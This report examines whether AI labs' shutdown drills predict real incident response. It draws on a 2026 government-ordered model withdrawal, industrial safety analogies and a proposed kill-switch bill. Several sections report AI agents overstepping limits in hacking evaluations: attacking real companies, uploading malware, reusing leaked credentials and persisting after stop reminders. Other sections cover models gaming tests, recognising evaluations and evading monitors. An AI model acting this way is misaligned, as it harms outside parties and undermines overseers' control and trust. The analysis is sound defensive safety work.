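| June 12, 1:15 p.m. | Officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
| 2:45 p.m. | The 90 minutes ran out, with the models still available |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals from using them |
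| That evening | Anthropic announced that it was disabling both models for all customers |
| July 1 | The models were available again |

The 90 minutes was a deadline, which Anthropic missed, so it does not measure how long a withdrawal takes. Anthropic has not published exactly when access ended, but the Inquirer reported that the company announced the withdrawal late on Friday. Anthropic therefore probably finished the technical work within about six and a half hours of the directive, and perhaps much sooner.

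The better-documented delay is the four hours and six minutes between the phone call and the directive. Anthropic spent at least part of that time asking what the security concern was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that chief executive Dario Amodei had refused to fix the problem, while a person briefed on the calls said the company had been happy to discuss it. Axios' *They screwed us* reports the same disagreement, citing other unnamed sources. In either account, the questions of whether the models should be taken down and who could insist on it took up most of the afternoon. A drill that began with a valid written order would have skipped this stage.

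### A total stop and a selective one

The directive barred foreign nationals from using the models, whether they were abroad, living in the United States or working for Anthropic. It did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. To exclude only foreign nationals, Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality, which an email address and a payment card don't reveal. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls for this. Anthropic said it had no option but to disable both models for everybody.

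Anthropic could cut off every customer within hours but could not cut off just the ones the government had named. The administration may never have expected it to cut off only those customers. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Amodei phoned Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

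A total stop requires a list of the places where the lab runs the model, and a selective stop also requires knowing who is using it. Labs have that information about their own work. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning runs while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI also had time to plan that pause. A lab whose emergency plan relies on shutting out one group of customers should rehearse that, because a successful total stop doesn't show that the lab can shut out only one group.

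The June withdrawal also showed that stopping a model can affect people far outside the lab. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes security companies that had been using Mythos to find software vulnerabilities and test their defences. More than a hundred executives signed a letter asking the administration to lift the ban. In Britain, an MP said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it was withdrawn. None of these people would have taken part in a drill at Anthropic. The effects could have been worse, since Fable 5 was new and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that its other models remained available. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies had built into their products over a year would be a harder test.

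This is better evidence about the technical means of ending public access than any drill a lab has published. The order was real, and Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But nobody resisted the withdrawal. The models did not try to keep running, no intruder held a copy, and Anthropic controlled the servers or had a contract with whoever did. The withdrawal was also less than a full shutdown, because Anthropic announced an end to customers' access but not to training or all internal use. Anthropic's statement doesn't explain how the company cut off its own foreign employees or checked that it had succeeded.

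The episode is even weaker evidence of whether a lab would stop a model on its own judgement. Anthropic obeyed the directive despite disagreeing with it, but Lutnick's letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". An on-call engineer responding to an ambiguous alert faces no such threat.

### Faults that a test cannot reveal

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for refineries and chemical plants have a similar problem. A valve that should close in an emergency may stand open for years, and if it seizes, nobody notices until a test or a real emergency. Tests find some of these hidden faults and miss others. A common approximation for the resulting risk is

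average chance of failure on demand ≈ C·λ·T/2 + (1−C)·λ·L/2

Here λ is the rate at which hidden faults arise, and C, the test coverage, is the share of them that a test can reveal. T is the time between tests. L is the time until a full replacement of the system or a real demand on it exposes the remaining faults. The halves appear because a fault can arise at any point in an interval, so on average it has lasted half the interval when someone finds it.

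Suppose a shutdown system develops a hidden fault once in 20 years on average (λ = 0.05 a year) and the lab replaces it every four years:

| Share of faults a test can reveal | Time between tests | Average chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Three months | 4.4% |
| 60% | One month | 4.1% |
| 90% | Three months | 1.6% |

Testing three times as often hardly lowers the chance of failure, because 4 of the 4.4 percentage points come from faults that the test can't reveal. Even hourly tests would leave the chance of failure at about 4%. A better test, run no more often, cuts it by almost two-thirds.

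Stopping a spare copy tests only a small part of a real shutdown. It would reveal an expired password or a bug in the stop command, but it would miss a data centre that nobody had added to the list, or a scheduling program that automatically restarts any important job that stops. Plant operators make a similar compromise when they close a shutdown valve only part of the way to avoid halting production. This shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it would close tightly enough to stop the flow. A lab could likewise stop a small share of a model's real copies during working hours. That would test more than stopping a spare copy, because it would involve the real machines and restart software, but it still wouldn't find a copy missing from the list.

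The fault rate in the example is also far too low for an AI lab. A refinery valve stays the same from year to year, but a lab keeps adding clusters, moving models and changing permissions, and any of these changes can break the switch. If hidden faults arise once a year, with 60% coverage, quarterly tests and the same four years, the approximation gives an 88% chance that the switch is broken when needed. The approximation overstates the risk at such high fault rates, and an exact calculation gives about 54%. The lab could therefore pass every quarterly test with a shutdown system that was broken more than half the time. The most useful extra test might be one after every large infrastructure change.

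The formula also assumes that faults arise by chance and remain until someone finds them. It does not account for an official who hesitates to give the order.

### Two failures at Salem

A safety system can also fail when it is really needed without anyone noticing. At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, an automatic system was supposed to shut down the Unit 1 reactor by opening two circuit breakers in series, either of which was enough to stop the reactor. On February 22, 1983, during a routine startup, both failed to open on a valid signal that a steam generator was low on water. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensee Event Report* (1983), operators shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later because they had seen the water levels falling.

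The reactor was off, and the staff did not realise that the automatic system had failed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* reports that control room indications and computer data both showed the failure. The plant restarted, and on February 25 the same two breakers failed again. This time operators took 25 seconds to shut the reactor down, according to the NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1983) for that day. The reactor was at low power both times and suffered no damage. *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem* describes the failures as the first time an American commercial reactor had not shut down automatically on a valid signal.

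The NRC's *Issue 75* traces both failures to worn relays that the plant had maintained improperly. A second breaker protects against independent failures, but it didn't help here because both breakers had received the same bad maintenance. The manual control still worked because it opened the breakers through a different mechanism, as *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* records. Plants later connected the automatic signal to that mechanism as well.

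Single breakers of this type had failed before. An NRC analysis mentions a failed routine test at Salem's second reactor in August 1982 and a real shutdown in January 1983 in which half of the automatic system did not work. The NRC's *Electrical Systems Minutes* (1983) add that nobody had run the breakers through life-cycle tests, which would have shown how they wore out. The NRC fined Salem's owners $850,000 for restarting with broken equipment, the largest fine it had imposed until then.

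An AI model can stop because the emergency command worked, because an engineer killed the job by hand, or because it happened to finish its task. All three look the same on a chart of running jobs, so after any stop, in a drill or a real event, someone should check which one caused it. If staff had to step in, the automatic shutdown failed its test even though the model is off.

### Generators in tests and in power failures

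American nuclear plants also provide a rare direct comparison between tests and real demands. Each plant has diesel generators that must start by themselves if it loses electricity from the grid. More than 95% of their starts are tests, so it is reasonable to ask whether the test record predicts what happens in a real power failure. Ma (2023), in *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, checked this for 95 plants. The study counted only real demands in which a generator had to start, take over the electrical load and keep running until normal power returned:

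| Real demands, 2003 to 2022 | Number | Failures expected | Failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | 597 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Taking the load and running for the first hour | 347 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Running after the first hour | 5,346 hours | 6.3 | 4 |

The expected number of failures comes from the industry's overall record, which consists mostly of tests. The results from real events are consistent with that record and slightly better. As with drills, the difference between tests and real events can be called a realism gap, and here it is too small to detect even after 20 years. A gap could still exist, because with no failures in 597 starts, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.5%, more than twice the rate the record predicts.

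These tests do so well because they use the real generator, in place, doing much of its real job, and a diesel engine cannot detect a test and change its behavior. If a lab's stop command had a comparable record on its real clusters, there would be good reason to trust that part of the shutdown.

However, the record doesn't cover all of a plant's emergency power supply. Ma's definition of a generator excludes the room's ventilation and the device that reconnects equipment in the right order, so a plant could lose emergency power even when the generator counted as a success. Averages can also mislead. One manufacturer's four generators failed 38 times, compared with the 12 failures expected from the industry average. AI labs build much of their own infrastructure, so one lab's results may be a poor guide to another's. No lab has hundreds of real shutdowns to compare with its tests.

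### OpenAI's new stopping rules

After the July incident, OpenAI announced three changes to how it stops a model. Each needs a different drill.

The best known is the half-hour rule. If staff receive a page about a model's behaviour and cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. According to the company's technical report, people are responsible for this pause, not software. The rule is an improvement because someone now needs a reason to let an activity continue, whereas in June someone needed a reason to stop the evaluation.

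Under the new rule, a tired engineer could still call the June 27 network-scan alert a false positive, because it suggested an intruder and there was none. A drill should therefore include correct alerts with innocent-sounding sources and measure how often staff dismiss them. Measuring only the time until a pause would miss these dismissals, because a dismissed alert never leads to one. OpenAI could also check for this without a drill by having a second team review a sample of the alerts that staff dismissed during normal operations.

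The drill should also time the response, starting from the model's first forbidden action. OpenAI's goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors surface a problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes. Even if everyone meets these targets, a model could keep working for an hour, plus the time the monitors took to detect the problem. The drill should include alerts of middling severity too, since only the most severe ones page somebody at any hour.

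OpenAI is also building tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, type of agent or evaluation task. A drill should measure how much these tools miss. An independent team could list everything running on the clusters, order a halt of one type, and count the workloads that kept running and the unrelated ones that stopped. The count should include workloads with wrong labels or none. In July, agents set up six workloads of their own and had no reason to label them as part of ExploitGym. If a halt stopped 200 labelled workloads but missed those six, its success rate would be 97%, even though it missed the workloads that mattered most.

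The third change is to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page within a short time. OpenAI was still working on this when it published its report in August. Axios quotes a broader goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". To test the automatic shutdown, planners would tell the on-call staff not to answer and see whether the evaluation ends. They should also test what happens when an engineer taps "acknowledge" and goes back to sleep. If that tap cancels the timer, the evaluation will keep running while nobody deals with the problem.

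An automatic stop also can't act on something the monitor never flags. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times, the monitoring missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. A termination drill that starts from a planted alert skips detection, so it would pass even if the monitor missed such attacks.

OpenAI has promised to decide who may pause or end an activity and who may approve restarting it. The decision to restart deserves its own drill, given how soon the company restarted its hacking evaluations in July. Planners could present managers with an incomplete repair and an approaching deadline, then record whether they keep the evaluations off.

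### The kill-switch bill

The two events of summer 2026 also led to a proposed law, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced in the US House on July 23. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to make the largest AI companies maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down. After a serious incident, the department could order a company to use these powers. Fines for violations could reach $2 million a day, or ten times as much if a company ignored an emergency order.

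The bill would settle part of the question of authority that took up the afternoon of June 12. A company could ask the department to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The bill would also require proof of shutdown, which most drills neglect. The company would have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and the department would have to check, for example by inspecting the site or examining the company's records. The department would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and whether to require backup systems that could take over from a model.

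It does not require drills. Companies would have to maintain a shutdown capability, but a check is compulsory only after an emergency order, so the first thorough test of a company's switch could be the emergency itself. The department could perhaps add a drill requirement when it writes the detailed rules. Ideally, it would specify a test on real systems, since a company could otherwise demonstrate its switch on a spare copy.

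The kill switch bill might not have applied to either of the events behind it. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents it as an answer to the OpenAI incident and to the government's "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic's models. The bill allows an emergency order only after an incident, such as a model evading a shutdown, escaping control, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and it does not list a jailbreak that has yet to do any harm.

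The OpenAI case is less clear. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers systems offered to outside customers and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and mainly involved a model that OpenAI had never released. A lawyer could argue that the bill still applies, because it defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, and because a commercial model also took part. A company under attack shouldn't have to settle that argument first. If Congress wants to cover events like this one, it could extend the bill to models that companies use only internally.

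In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to lead their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### Copies that nobody can recall

All of this assumes that the lab controls the computers running the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models and run them on a machine with no connection to the developer. The developer can close its own service, but it has no list of the other copies and no way to stop them. It could build an off switch into the software, but whoever runs a copy could remove it.

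The bill hardly addresses this problem. Its duties fall on companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar and earn at least $500 million a year from it, although the department must consider how companies make weights available when it updates the definitions. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu bases his own case for urgency on what "advanced closed-weight models" are already doing, and those are the models that a company can switch off.

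An open-weight developer's drill results may not apply to copies of its models that other people run. Z.ai, the one company that reported a live drill, also reported that it could roll a model back worldwide within 12 hours. But it has published the weights of many of its models, and for those the claim can be true only of the copies it hosts itself.

Others have proposed cutting off what a model needs, such as credentials or chips, instead of stopping the model itself. Axios describes a Salesforce product that blocks the credentials an AI agent uses, which could halt the agent's work inside a company regardless of who made the model. Salesforce claims the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, and a red team could usefully test that claim. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid licence. In principle, these could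 stop a copy of a model anywhere. But existing versions of the mechanism would need better protection against tampering, countries would have to agree to build it into all advanced chips, and the many chips already in use would be unaffected.

If someone steals a copy of a closed model's weights, the developer can shut down every copy it owns and pass every check in its plan while the stolen copy keeps running. A drill for weight theft should therefore measure how much of the weights file leaves the lab's network before someone cuts the connection, and should not count a shutdown as success.

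## What changes when the adversary is an AI system?

An AI agent can work faster than a human intruder, run as hundreds of copies and try again after engineers fix the first problem. A lab that has practised only against a human red team may therefore have practised against too easy an opponent. An AI model that plays the adversary in a drill may also recognise that it is in one, and may act differently than it would in a real event.

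Human attackers can use AI agents to act faster and in greater numbers. Smith (2025) reported that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Labs need to prepare for attacks by many fast agents even if their own models never misbehave.

### Speed

Anthropic's 2026 incidents give a rough idea of how fast an AI system can act. According to Anthropic, each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Mythos 5, the model that uploaded malware to the Python registry, took almost 1,900 actions, or at least 55 an hour on average. It reached the internet at about its 30th action and had settled on its plan by about the 70th, which at a steady pace would be at most 45 minutes later.

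The attack then slowed down. Mythos 5 did not publish the package that real machines installed until about action 1,400, which at the same pace was 7 to 24 hours later. Someone watching the run live would have had plenty of time to stop it, so speed doesn't explain why Anthropic missed it. There was much less time after publication. The registry's security system removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it.

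*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns that some incidents could move faster than people can decide what to do. It recommends automatic "circuit breakers" for accidental losses of control, and planned, escalating measures against a system that deliberately resists. The paper deals with catastrophes much larger than anything in 2026, but the distinction matters for a lab too. Responders may not know at first which kind of incident they are facing, so a drill that tells them makes the decision easier than it may be in a real incident.

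### Many agents at once

About 700 OpenAI agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face. If each had worked at Mythos 5's minimum average pace, together they would have taken more than 19,000 actions in the half hour that OpenAI now gives its staff to resolve an alert. Nobody could read that many log entries in time. A red team of five people produces far fewer, so defenders who practise against one learn methods of investigation that may not work against a large group of agents.

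Agents can also act alike without communicating. Four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company after confusing it with their fictional target. Copies of one model often make the same odd mistake, which two human attackers would rarely do, so a responder who finds one misbehaving run should search for others.

In July 2026, agents built on one another's work during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet, including trying to insert malicious code into a public software project. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. OpenAI (2026) adds that its model GPT‑5.6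 Sol reused a credential that another lab's agent had left in public.

UK AISI could stop all of these agents because it was running them all. If they had been running at two companies, neither company could have stopped the other's agents, and an internal drill at one wouldn't have tested how quickly it could get the other to act. Not every AI incident involves many agents, however. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved a single agent, and the company found no attempt to coordinate.

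### Persistence after the first fix

OpenAI's agents were back on the internet less than two days after the July rebuild. Gruetzemacher's framework explains why this kind of failure is likely. It separates containment, which halts an incident, from neutralisation, which removes the threat. Responders who lift containment before removing the threat face the same threat again, so a drill that ends with containment stops too early.

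Telling a model to stop may also work only briefly. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope:

| Model turns since the reminder | Share of replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

If a responder sent such a message, saw the agent stop and closed the incident, they could be wrong minutes later. Mythos 5 may not be typical, since it did worse than Anthropic's other production models in most of the company's later tests. But UK AISI describes a model that was just as persistent in a hacking test that a setup error had made impossible to solve. It kept trying to cheat until it ran code on an outside service and set off the institute's own security alert.

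A model can persist without being determined to resist its operators. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model began attacking real systems after its assigned target shut down. When Anthropic replayed the run with an added instruction that let the model end an impossible task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that the target was gone.

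In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command failed because Anthropic had set up the test incorrectly. The model tried to quit seven more times during the run and also broke into an unrelated organisation's system. Each attempt to quit was a useful warning that a human intruder wouldn't usually give, and a lab could easily test whether such a request reaches a person.

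### Who noticed the test incidents

The organisations running the tests took very different amounts of time to notice that something was wrong:

| Incident | Who noticed | Time to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, case from January | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR in August | About seven months |
| Anthropic, three cases, the earliest from April | Anthropic, in a search of old transcripts in July | Up to three months |
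| UK AISI, with Anthropic and OpenAI models | UK AISI's security team, from unusual data transfers | About three days |
| Irregular, with OpenAI models | Irregular, which told OpenAI on July 29 | Not disclosed |

Anthropic moved quickly once it began its review, but it took a competitor's announcement to prompt that review. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. It had identified three incidents by the next day and notified Irregular, the partner that had built the tests, on July 27.

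UK AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert, but the alert came three days after the activity began. The institute says its general security monitoring caught the activity and that it had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran. The institute was also partly lucky that a human reviewer on the software project rejected the malicious code.

The model developers also learned of these incidents late. OpenAI learned on August 3 that its model was involved in the UK AISI incident, six days after the institute contained it. In most lab drills, the lab itself gets the alert, but in a real incident an outside tester may get it first.

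Other developers have had similar incidents. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). A drill scenario of this kind is therefore now plausible for any large lab.

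### When a model recognises the drill

The newest models very often raise the possibility that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure doesn't show how often the model was sure of this or acted differently as a result.

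A narrower measure gives a lower figure. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a system in which an AI investigator examines a model's internal activity for signs that it is treating a situation as a test, and a judge then scores whether this awareness shaped something the model did. The judge found that it had in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

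Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

Passing a drill is less informative if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but misbehaves in half of the situations it takes to be real. If it suspects a test in 96% of drills, it will misbehave in only 2% of them and has a 36% chance of passing 50 in a row. If planners could make the drills convincing enough that it suspected a test in only about half of them, it would misbehave in about a quarter and almost certainly fail at least one of the first 20.

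The same problem affects a shutdown drill. If responders order a model to stop and it obeys, the drill has tested the order and the equipment. But if the model suspected a test, its obedience is weak evidence that it would obey when it thought nobody was checking. The responders also haven't practised dealing with a model that doesn't stop.

Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, for better if the stated purpose was right and for worse if it was wrong.

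peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, seems to contradict this. One added line, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on a task from 34% to 7%. The previous version hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. But the line also revealed what the benchmark measured, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding that the purpose matters more than the label. It is also a tentative result from one environment and a couple of days' work.

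A lab can make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI has found that models recognise tests less often when the tests are built from real usage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built tests that models from 2025 could not reliably distinguish from real deployment. The 96% figure suggests that current models might be able to tell the same tests apart from deployment.

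Evidence from ordinary use avoids the problem, because nobody has set up a test. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X and found 698 incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain all of the increase. The collection shows that such behaviour happens outside tests, but it can't show how often, because people post behaviour that they notice and find striking.

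### When a model takes reality for a drill

The models in the Anthropic incidents made the reverse error. Three of the four, which had been told they had no internet access, either explained away signs of the real internet or assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. The fourth, the early Opus 4.6, also treated outside systems as part of the exercise but never described them as simulated.

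Mythos 5 could recognise signs of a real system when it saw them out of context. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own, and they judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly identified the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. At one point it wrote that the registry's protection against bots seemed like the real internet. In its next step it wrote that the attack would be wrong if the registry were real, but concluded that the internet was probably simulated.

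Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what the model wrote more than what it did. When Anthropic replayed the point where Mythos 5 committed to the attack and added signs of a real system, the model said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still took actions outside its sandbox about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from attacking by the original route.

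With Opus 4.7, permission mattered more. The model already knew that its target was a real company, and further proof made almost no difference. In replays it continued to interact with the company's system about 69% of the time. That fell to 23% when Anthropic added a notice that access was forbidden, and to zero after a direct instruction from the operator. A drill that tests whether a model will stop at a boundary should therefore vary the model's permissions as well as how real the setting looks.

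In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe they were attacking simulated targets. It withdrew that judgement in September, saying it had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. Responders could make the same mistake during an incident if they trust a model's written explanation of why it acted.

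Training may contribute to the error. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one will usually be right. However, Anthropic did not find a single cause for the behaviour.

A recreated incident can't fully show what a model would do in a real one. Anthropic built a simulated hacking task in which the only solution lay outside the permitted limits, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run Anthropic reviewed, the model had correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake. An automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates would probably be lower in a fixed test.

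UK AISI's researchers are less willing to excuse such results. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked in simulations even where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. I think this is the safer rule for a lab, because models have already mistaken the real internet for a simulated one, and a model that does harm whenever it thinks a situation is fake could then harm real people.

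The error also makes it risky to tell a model during a drill that nothing around it is real. Saying so may make the model more aggressive, which is useful for testing defenders. But if the sandbox has a gap, saying so could also encourage the model to attack real systems.

### Finding planted misbehaviour

A lab can also plant a problem inside a model and see whether its investigators find it. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it without knowing what it was. Three teams succeeded. The fourth team, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not find the objective.

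The study shows that skilled people with enough access can find a hidden objective deliberately trained into a model. It doesn't show that they would find three-quarters of naturally arising problems, because, as with error seeding, that estimate would hold only if planted and natural problems were equally easy to find. The teams also knew they were supposed to look for something, which investigators examining an ordinary new model don't know.

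Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 suggests that natural problems can be harder to find. Its audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as the model later showed. There was a faint sign when Anthropic compared two versions of the model, one trained with some early exercises meant to teach appropriate boundaries and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic released it. It now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

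Planted misbehaviour is more useful for checking whether a test works. Anthropic ran eight of its production models through a simplified recreation of the Hugging Face attack, and none of them attacked. This result alone could mean that the models were safe or that the test couldn't provoke the behaviour. Anthropic therefore tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in how its tasks were scored. That version attacked in 38% of runs, so the test can reveal at least one kind of dangerous model. The production models might still have passed because they recognised the simulation.

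Anthropic relies partly on this kind of evidence when it judges its own models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's experience with adversarially designed training makes severe, widespread hidden misalignment "somewhat unlikely". The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Fable 5.2 may already avoid planted traps but not natural ones. On a set of tasks with planted opportunities to cheat, peralice found that the model cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. That was only one task, and peralice had raised the target score to make it harder. If the pattern holds, a lab that tests its models only with planted traps will underestimate how often they cheat.

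## How could a lab design drills whose results predict its real response?

A lab's drills are most likely to predict its real response if staff can't tell them from real events, if stopping something has real consequences, and if someone later compares the results with real events. No AI lab appears to have published that comparison. Hospitals have come closest, because cardiac arrests are common enough to study and hospitals record whether the patient lived.

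### Mock cardiac arrests

In a mock code, an instructor announces a cardiac arrest on a working ward, and whoever is on duty treats a mannequin. According to *Assessment of the Quality of Pediatric Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, organisers pick a random time without telling staff because surprise creates difficulties and emotions similar to those of a real arrest.

*Simulation-based mock codes significantly correlate with improved pediatric patient cardiopulmonary arrest survival* (Andreatta, Saxton et al., 2011) describes a children's hospital that called mock codes at random, and increasingly often, over 48 months. Survival after real cardiac arrests rose to about 50% and stayed there for three years. The correlation between the number of mock codes and the survival rate was 0.87, but any two quantities that rise over the same four years will correlate. If the number of experienced nurses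 had also risen each year, it would have correlated with survival just as well.

Comparing different hospitals in the same year avoids that problem. Josey, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Hospitals with More-active Participation in Conducting Standardized In-situ Mock Codes*, did this for 26 hospitals in one American healthcare system, which ran 572 mock codes in two years. They split the hospitals into more and less active halves, allowing for size, and looked at what happened to 3,289 patients who had a real cardiac arrest in 2017:

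| | More active hospitals | Less active hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mock codes per 100 beds per year (median) | 17.6 | 3.2 |
| Defibrillation within two minutes in mock codes | 35.0% | 25.8% |
| Survival after a real arrest | 42.8% | 31.8% |
| Survival in large hospitals | 35.1% | 28.9% |
| Survival in medium-sized hospitals | 63.7% | 39.8% |
| Survival in small hospitals | 51.3% | 57.6% |

The odds of dying after an arrest were 38% lower in the more active hospitals, and adjusting for how ill each hospital's patients were did not change this. But in mock codes, the more active hospitals scored no better than the others on resuscitation quality or teamwork, and were only somewhat quicker to defibrillate. Survival was much more clearly related to the number of drills than to the scores, so the study is better evidence that drills train people than that they measure readiness. Josey and colleagues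 had drill scores and survival rates for every hospital, so they could have tested directly whether the scores predicted survival, but they compared only the two groups.

The training effect is uncertain too. Instructors at each hospital decided how many mock codes to run, and a well-managed hospital may run more of them and also save more patients for other reasons. Michigan Medicine's *Building a Better ‘Code Blue’* describes hospitals with high survival rates that held realistic mock codes, but one of them also sent senior doctors to support trainees and another had a specially trained core team. The gap of 24 percentage points in medium-sized hospitals is hard to attribute to roughly one extra drill a month per 100 beds. Josey and colleagues argue that the active hospitals weren't simply better at everything, because overall death rates were no different in the two groups, but they still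 call for a randomised trial.

A children's heart unit came closer to the comparison an AI lab needs by measuring the same delay in drills and in real cardiac arrests. *Improved Code Team Performance and Outcomes* reports that staff gave the first dose of adrenaline sooner in both after the unit introduced mock codes. But both delays fell over the same years, which doesn't show that a team's time in one drill would have predicted its time in the next arrest. Single hospitals also see few cases. *The Impact of Mock Code Simulation on the Resuscitation Practice* covers 13 children before a programme began and 19 after, and with 13 patients, one extra survivor raises the survival rate by almost eight percentage points.

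An AI lab has one advantage over a hospital because its systems can automatically log alerts, acknowledgements and stop commands in both drills and real events. In Josey and colleagues' study, instructors recorded the time of each action in a mock code by clicking on a checklist, but nobody did the same in real arrests.

### Five kinds of drill

No single exercise can test the whole response chain well. A lab could instead run five kinds, each aimed at the steps that the others miss:

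| Drill | What planners hide, and from whom | What they time | What counts as failure | Steps tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled check | Nothing | From the planted event to the engineer's acknowledgement | The page arrives late or never | Signal |
| Blind injection | The whole test, from responders and their managers | From the planted event to a correct report | Nobody reports it, or somebody dismisses it | Signal and recognition |
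| No-notice decision | That it is a test, from on-call staff and whoever can authorise a stop | From the report to the order to stop | No order, a late order, or one that somebody lifts too soon | Decision |
| Live stop | The number and location of extra copies, from the engineers doing the stopping | From the order to the confirmed end of the last copy | A copy survives or restarts, or staff wrongly confirm the stop | Stop and verification |
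| Outside exercise | The scenario, from responders at every organisation involved | From an outsider's first warning to effective action | The warning gets lost, or each organisation waits for the other | The whole chain |

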